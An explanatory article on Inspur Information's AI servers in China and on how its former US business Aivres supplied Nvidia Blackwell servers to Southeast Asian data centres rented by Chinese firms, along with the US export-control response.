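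In September 2023 Inspur also announced an investment in Yunsilicon, a Shanghai start-up that designs data-centre chips. In August 2025 it introduced the Metabrain SD200, its most ambitious product for Chinese AI chips. The SD200 is a supernode, which means that its 64 chips have such fast links that software can treat them as one computer. It can hold a model with four trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Inspur says that the SD200 takes 7.3 milliseconds to produce each token, or fragment of text, with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. A companion system, the HC1000, is supposed to bring the cost of a million tokens below one yuan.

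These are Inspur's own measurements. The SD200 proves that Inspur can build a large machine without Nvidia, but not that customers have bought many.

### Does one platform take 90% of AI chips?

In March 2026 Inspur said its open architecture let one platform support 90% of the industry's AI chips, as well as processors from different families, and cut the time between chip and finished system to six to eight months. 钛媒体's *1200亿美元之上，中国服务器厂商重新排位* repeats the claim alongside those of rival companies.

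Inspur's 90% figure could mean nine in ten chip models on the market or nine in ten chips sold. Leaving out a large maker such as Huawei would affect the share of chips sold far more than the share of models.

"Support" is vague too. A common module like the one in X-MAN 4.0 makes it easier to fit a new accelerator into a server, but engineers still have to adapt the drivers, the compiler and the libraries the chips use to communicate. 钛媒体 points out that a model moved to a different chip often runs, but well below reasonable performance. A platform could therefore accept 90% of chips but run far fewer of them well enough for customers.

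The six to eight months is within the range that the common module was meant to shorten in 2019, and no shorter than Inspur's average for all its development projects. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, claims three to six months for its own open supernode, although the two companies may not measure from the same start and end points.

A more useful test would measure how long a customer's own model takes to reach its target speed after the customer changes chips. Large internet companies already do something like this. An employee of a Chinese chipmaker told 钛媒体 that these companies run their own models repeatedly before buying, then compare the total cost, including software and the reliability of supply.

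### Pressure from customers and chipmakers

Even if the platform works as described, Inspur needs customers who don't want to design their own. Alibaba increasingly does. In 2025 it introduced a Panjiu supernode with 128 chips, and it has its own accelerators and links to connect them. Alibaba can also test a design on real work in its cloud, which Inspur cannot do without a partner.

Chipmakers are also building large systems that connect many accelerators. Huawei showed a system of 1,024 accelerators in 2026 and says it has installed more than 750 of its earlier supernodes, which have 384 each. MetaX puts 64 of its GPUs in one rack, and Moore Threads connects 256 across two racks. These companies know their own chips and software better than any server maker does, but MetaX and Moore Threads have less experience with cooling, power and repairs.

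The number of chips in a machine may matter less than this competition suggests. 钛媒体 cites a reference design from the Shanghai AI Laboratory in which increasing a closely linked group from eight to 32 chips improved training by 20% and inference (running a trained model) by 42%. Increasing it to 512 chips raised those gains only to 21% and 45%. On those figures, Inspur's 64-chip machine is at only a small disadvantage to one with 1,024 chips, at least for the model in that calculation.

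Inspur may still get the order when a customer uses its own design, since someone has to build the racks. The November 2026 article on 浪潮信息 cites broker research that describes the company as a core manufacturing partner of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, both for its own designs and for theirs. Building customers' designs would keep Inspur's factories busy, but it is closer to ODM work than to the joint design that Inspur promotes. ODMs' direct sales already made up 50.2% of world server revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

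### A bigger market with more Chinese chips

These companies are competing for a fast-growing market. Chinese buyers took 4.73 million servers in 2025, 14.7% more than the year before, and spent 466 billion yuan on them, 55.3% more, according to an industry association's figures in Xinhua's *中 서버 산업 매출 100조원 돌파...AI 서버 성장세 '뚜렷'* (2026). AI servers made up 16% of the units and 54% of the spending. Inspur Information's worldwide server revenue that year was 154.6 billion yuan. That equals 33% of Chinese spending but includes sales outside China, so the company's share of the Chinese market must have been lower.

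A growing share of accelerator spending in China is going to Chinese products. In a July 2026 survey of 60 Chinese executives, respondents said Chinese accelerators made up 30% of their current accelerator budgets and expected that share to be 46% over the next year. The sample is small, and the companies may not buy what they plan to.

Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post, citing two unnamed sources, that ByteDance had bought tens of thousands of AI processors from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company, and was talking to other Chinese chipmakers. A week later, Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, put the planned purchase at 50,000 or more chips for inference. At eight chips per server, 50,000 would fill 6,250 servers. Neither report identifies the server manufacturer. Inspur would be an obvious candidate, and it would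 not need a licence if the other parts were also Chinese.

### Who can build servers for the H200?

Some Chinese companies can now buy a much better Nvidia chip, the H200, which scores nearly 16,000 on the BIS scale, over three times the limit set in 2022. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse such exports to China and began considering applications case by case, with conditions on testing, quantities and customer checks.

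The checks have not always been convincing. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes a New York Times investigation, published in November 2026, that traced two approved buyers to empty offices in buildings where receptionists did not know the companies. The investigation also found that executives of the approved companies often had links to firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military.

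It is unclear who assembles the servers for these chips. Approval for a buyer does not extend to Inspur Information, which would need its own licence, and US policy is to deny it one. The assembler is more likely to be a manufacturer that is not on the Entity List. One candidate is Foxconn Industrial Internet, which was already benefiting from Chinese demand for AI servers in 2024. A hyperscaler with permission to buy H200s would therefore probably have to use one of Inspur's competitors, even for racks that Inspur had designed.

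## How do servers from Inspur's former US business reach Chinese companies abroad?

Chinese companies cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips, but they can rent them in other countries. US rules still keep Blackwell, the generation after the H200, out of China. Beijing has also blocked Chinese companies from importing the H200, according to The Wire China, and few sales had gone through by July 2026. Data centres in Indonesia and Malaysia could in practice buy Blackwell servers without a US licence until November 2026. Some of them bought from Aivres, a California company that was Inspur's US business until it changed its name.

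In California, Nvidia sells chips to Aivres, which builds them into servers and exports the servers to a data-centre operator in Southeast Asia. The operator owns the servers and keeps them there. A Chinese company pays the operator for computing time and sends its work over the internet.

### What is Aivres?

Aivres inherited the business that Inspur had built around its Californian factories. In its August 2023 interim report, five months after BIS listed Inspur Group, Inspur Information called its wholly owned US distributor Aivres Systems instead of Inspur Systems, according to Pao (2026) in the Asia Times article *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*. The next annual report, published in April 2024, did not mention Aivres or any US operations. The New York Times found that the renamed company had kept its offices and staff, Eastern Mirror reported.

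A columnist for the Chinese finance site Eastmoney told Asia Times that Aivres had become a sister company of Inspur Information and was no longer its subsidiary. If so, Inspur Information's revenue no longer includes Aivres's exports, so those exports do not explain the jump in Inspur Information's overseas sales in 2024.

Aivres's current ownership is less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur owned a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. Asia Times reported this as a 33% stake in Aivres itself, which is not necessarily the same. Deutscher (2026) calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*. Some Chinese commentators claim that China Greatwall Technology Group, a state-owned company that is not on the Entity List, now controls all of Aivres, but they cite no announcement. Aivres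 does not publish its ownership, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, so the one-third figure depends on the Journal's reporting.

The most recent investigation, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, published on 25 November 2026, was mainly about ownership. CBS asked C4ADS, a nonprofit in Washington, to analyse Nvidia's business relationships since 2023 using court records and dozens of corporate filings (Faisal, 2026, *CBS Investigation*). CBS concluded that Aivres and another Californian company, RiCloud AI, were Chinese-owned. For Aivres, that would be consistent with Inspur holding only a third if other Chinese investors held enough of the rest.

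The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *CBS* (2026) that Aivres also has Nvidia's highest partner status. RiCloud has a lower status, "preferred partner", which Deutscher says still lets a company buy high-end GPUs and receive software and technical support. Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic US sales in its filings, so a sale to a Chinese-owned company in San Jose is recorded the same way as one to any other American customer, even if the servers are about to leave the country.

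### 32 racks in Jakarta

In 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced one order from beginning to end. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system from Aivres for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so the order included 2,304 chips at about $43,000 each. By October 2025, Indosat was installing the racks at a site in Jakarta.

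The customer for this computing power was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who heads the AI institute at Fudan University. The Journal's sources said that university representatives took part in the negotiations, although INF Tech signed the contract. Tom's Hardware noted that INF Tech, Indosat and Fudan were not on the Entity List and that the deal therefore seemed legitimate, a view that lawyers shared.

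The sources also said that Aivres had helped find INF Tech, and that Indosat bought the servers only once it had a tenant. If so, Aivres knew who would use the machines, which a manufacturer selling to a telecoms company may not. Export rules often depend on what the seller knows, so the same conduct could be much riskier for Aivres under a rule that covers the tenant.

### 36,000 chips for ByteDance

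In March 2026 the Journal described a plan more than 15 times as large. According to the summary in Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, which Aolani was getting from Aivres. The plan involved roughly 36,000 chips, or about 72 per system, so these were probably full racks like the ones in Jakarta.

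The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 a chip, which is 60% more than Indosat paid per chip. The Malaysian estimate may include storage and networking that the Indonesian price didn't, and parts had also become more expensive.

Aolani was to own and run the cluster. Its existing hardware was worth about $100 million, according to the *WSJ* as cited by Particle.news, so the project would have increased the value of its hardware some 25 times. An operator in that position depends heavily on its tenant, regardless of who owns the machines. Aolani told Reuters that it follows all applicable export rules. The Journal's figures are for a planned cluster and do not show how many of the 36,000 chips Aolani has installed.

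Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *ByteDance acquires 36,000 Nvidia chips to boost AI outside China* that ByteDance wanted the machines for AI research outside China. That research could include training new models as well as running finished ones.

Aivres is only one way Chinese companies get computing power abroad. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes ByteDance's arrangement in Norway with the British cloud company Nscale. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* (Stocktwits) reports that Barron's identified Tencent as the customer for 15,000 Blackwell chips that Datasection, a Japanese company, planned to put in Osaka and Sydney. Stopping Aivres would therefore make it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's chips, but would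 not end the practice.

### What the shipping records show

The best evidence on the size of Aivres's business is the New York Times article *How a Blacklisted Chinese Tech Giant Kept Buying America's Best A.I. Chips*, published on 6 September 2026. It is based on thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts. Some of the trade data came from ImportGenius, a company that collects customs records. Reporters also visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California and interviewed more than a dozen officials, executives and analysts.

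The newspaper counted at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology that Aivres exported to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips. At the prices in the two Journal reports, $3 billion would buy 43,000 to 69,000 chips. The range is rough because the records give the value of whole machines, and smaller Blackwell servers cost less per chip than full racks.

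Kommersant names the recipients as Megaspeed and Aolani, two cloud operators in Malaysia that serve Alibaba and other Chinese companies. According to Asia Times, the Times found that the servers were ultimately for customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. Shipping records are good evidence of what crossed a border and its value, but they can't show who logs in to a server afterwards, so the newspaper had to rely on contracts, visits and interviews for that.

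Many reports of the CBS investigation repeat the $3 billion figure. Kommersant attributes it to the Times, so its report is not a second confirmation. The figure also should not be added to the $2.5 billion for ByteDance, because the two may overlap. The Times's count ended in February 2026, before the Journal reported the ByteDance plan, but Aolani may already have received some of the machines by then.

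### Did the servers go to China?

In the case the Journal traced, the racks were in Jakarta and INF Tech used them remotely. In the ByteDance plan, too, the chips were to stay in Malaysia. Some news reports, however, treat these exports as smuggling. Eastern Mirror's summary of the Times investigation said the machines went to Southeast Asia and were then diverted to China, and Asia Times wrote that the Journal had found the same diversion for some of Aivres's Blackwell servers.

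Other restricted hardware has reached China. In late 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training models on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips removed from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Decoder. Tom's Hardware reported that Sharetronic, a Chinese Nvidia partner, had bought 300 Super Micro and Dell servers with banned GPUs for $92 million. Dell said it had no record of the alleged sales. Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers that Chinese government filings later linked to a Shanghai AI company, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). Bloomberg, which found the filings, did not say how the Shanghai company got the servers.

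Procurement records show some smaller purchases. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counted at least 56 restricted American-designed chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million. Buyers often hid the chips in large orders covering many products. Public contracts probably show only a fraction of the trade, but 56 chips is fewer than a single one of the Jakarta racks holds.

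None of these cases involves an Aivres server, but they show that a server sold lawfully to a data centre in Southeast Asia can later disappear from it. For Aivres's servers, the evidence for remote use is much stronger than the evidence for smuggling.

Some chips can legally enter China under the H200 licences. New Matrix in Beijing, one of the approved companies that the New York Times traced to an empty office, had clearance to assemble H200 servers, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). New Matrix has no obvious record of building such servers, and it has ties to Wise Road, which is on a US blacklist.

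### Why the Entity List does not stop Aivres

The Entity List restricts exports to the companies it names, and BIS has not named Aivres. Nvidia's chip sales to Aivres in California are not exports, because the chips stay in the country. When Aivres ships the finished servers abroad, it is the exporter, and whether it needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the use. Inspur's listing does not by itself restrict sales to Aolani or Indosat, which are separate companies.

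| Step | Licence needed before 19 November 2026? | Licence needed since then? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Aivres in California | No, unless Aivres is buying for Inspur | No, unless Aivres is buying for Inspur |
| Aivres exports servers to an operator in Indonesia or Malaysia | In practice, no | Yes, with an exception for US-headquartered users |
| The operator rents computing power to a Chinese company | Lawyers said no | Yes, above a threshold |
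| Someone moves the servers to China | Yes | Yes |

The suspended affiliates rule would not have covered Aivres either, however much of it Inspur owned, because the rule exempted US companies.

The stronger legal argument against Aivres is that it buys restricted American products on behalf of Inspur, its blacklisted Chinese parent. US law bars any company, anywhere, from doing this for a blacklisted company. The Times reported that Aivres carried on Inspur's work and helped it build a global network, and the companies' shared history and staff also support the argument. But the servers went to operators that were not on the list, and Inspur could profit from Aivres as a shareholder without ever receiving a chip. The case would probably depend on evidence that outsiders have not seen, such as who places the orders and who decides which customers get the servers.

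Guidance that BIS issued in May 2026 could make a buyer's ownership matter more. Asia Times says the guidance requires chipmakers to get a licence before selling advanced products to any company whose ultimate parent is in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. It is unclear whether this covers sales within the United States, or whether a one-third shareholder counts as an ultimate parent. CBS reported six months later that Aivres was still buying Nvidia's chips.

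Federal officials have begun looking into Aivres's business, according to four of them who spoke anonymously to the Times. It is unclear how far the inquiry has got. In November, AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) noted that the US government had not accused Aivres or RiCloud of wrongdoing.

### The argument over renting

Nvidia defends these sales. Its spokesman John Rizzo said in response to the Times that the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners, which work with it to ensure that sales comply with US rules. Asked about Tencent's use of chips in Japan, Nvidia said that the rules allow such clouds "by design". It argued that winning their business helps keep American technology in the lead.

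Critics reply that an export ban achieves little if the banned customer can use the same chip over the internet. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, said, "Foreign countries shouldn't be able to end-run export bans on American technology." The US government had the same concern in 2024, when it made G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, as a condition of keeping its access to Nvidia chips.

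Both sides have a point. Renting a chip is less secure for the tenant than owning one, because the operator can cut off a tenant if the US government demands it, while nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. But a model trained in Malaysia is a set of files, and its owner can copy them to China before losing access.

Congress has been considering two bills. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of American chips through the cloud, and the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling and diversion, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March. In September both still needed further votes in Congress and the president's signature. Neither is mainly about ownership, so a Chinese-owned company in California could still buy chips from Nvidia under either.

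Dave McCormick, a Republican senator who supports the remote-access bill, said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for this kind of use. BIS acted without the bill by issuing a rule on 19 November that controls the export of the chips rather than remote access to them. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS called the change a "logical extension" of its existing licence requirements. In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments, though Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. Deals such as the one in Jakarta may therefore be less safe than they looked when Indosat signed.

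The licensing threshold is low compared with the size of these projects. A licence is necessary once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points on BIS's processing scale. That is about 750 H200s, or fewer of the faster Blackwell chips. INF Tech's 2,304 chips would be well over the limit.

### Shipments stop

Nvidia responded within days by telling partners, including Dell and Supermicro, to suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to an industry insider cited in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. The insider described the halt as temporary, but the Financial Times reported that this was unclear. If Nvidia gave Aivres the same instruction, Aivres can no longer ship to the region where its known Chinese-linked business was.

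Companies then put unusually many Nvidia chips up for sale, CNBC reported, including thousands of B300s, a high-end Blackwell model. The chips had probably been meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. Lenders have also become cautious. When a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients recently asked to extend its loans, the lenders delayed the process.

Operators that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future exports. An industry expert told Yicai that operators in the region would look for customers outside China or try other hardware, including Chinese AI chips, though these still need time to mature.
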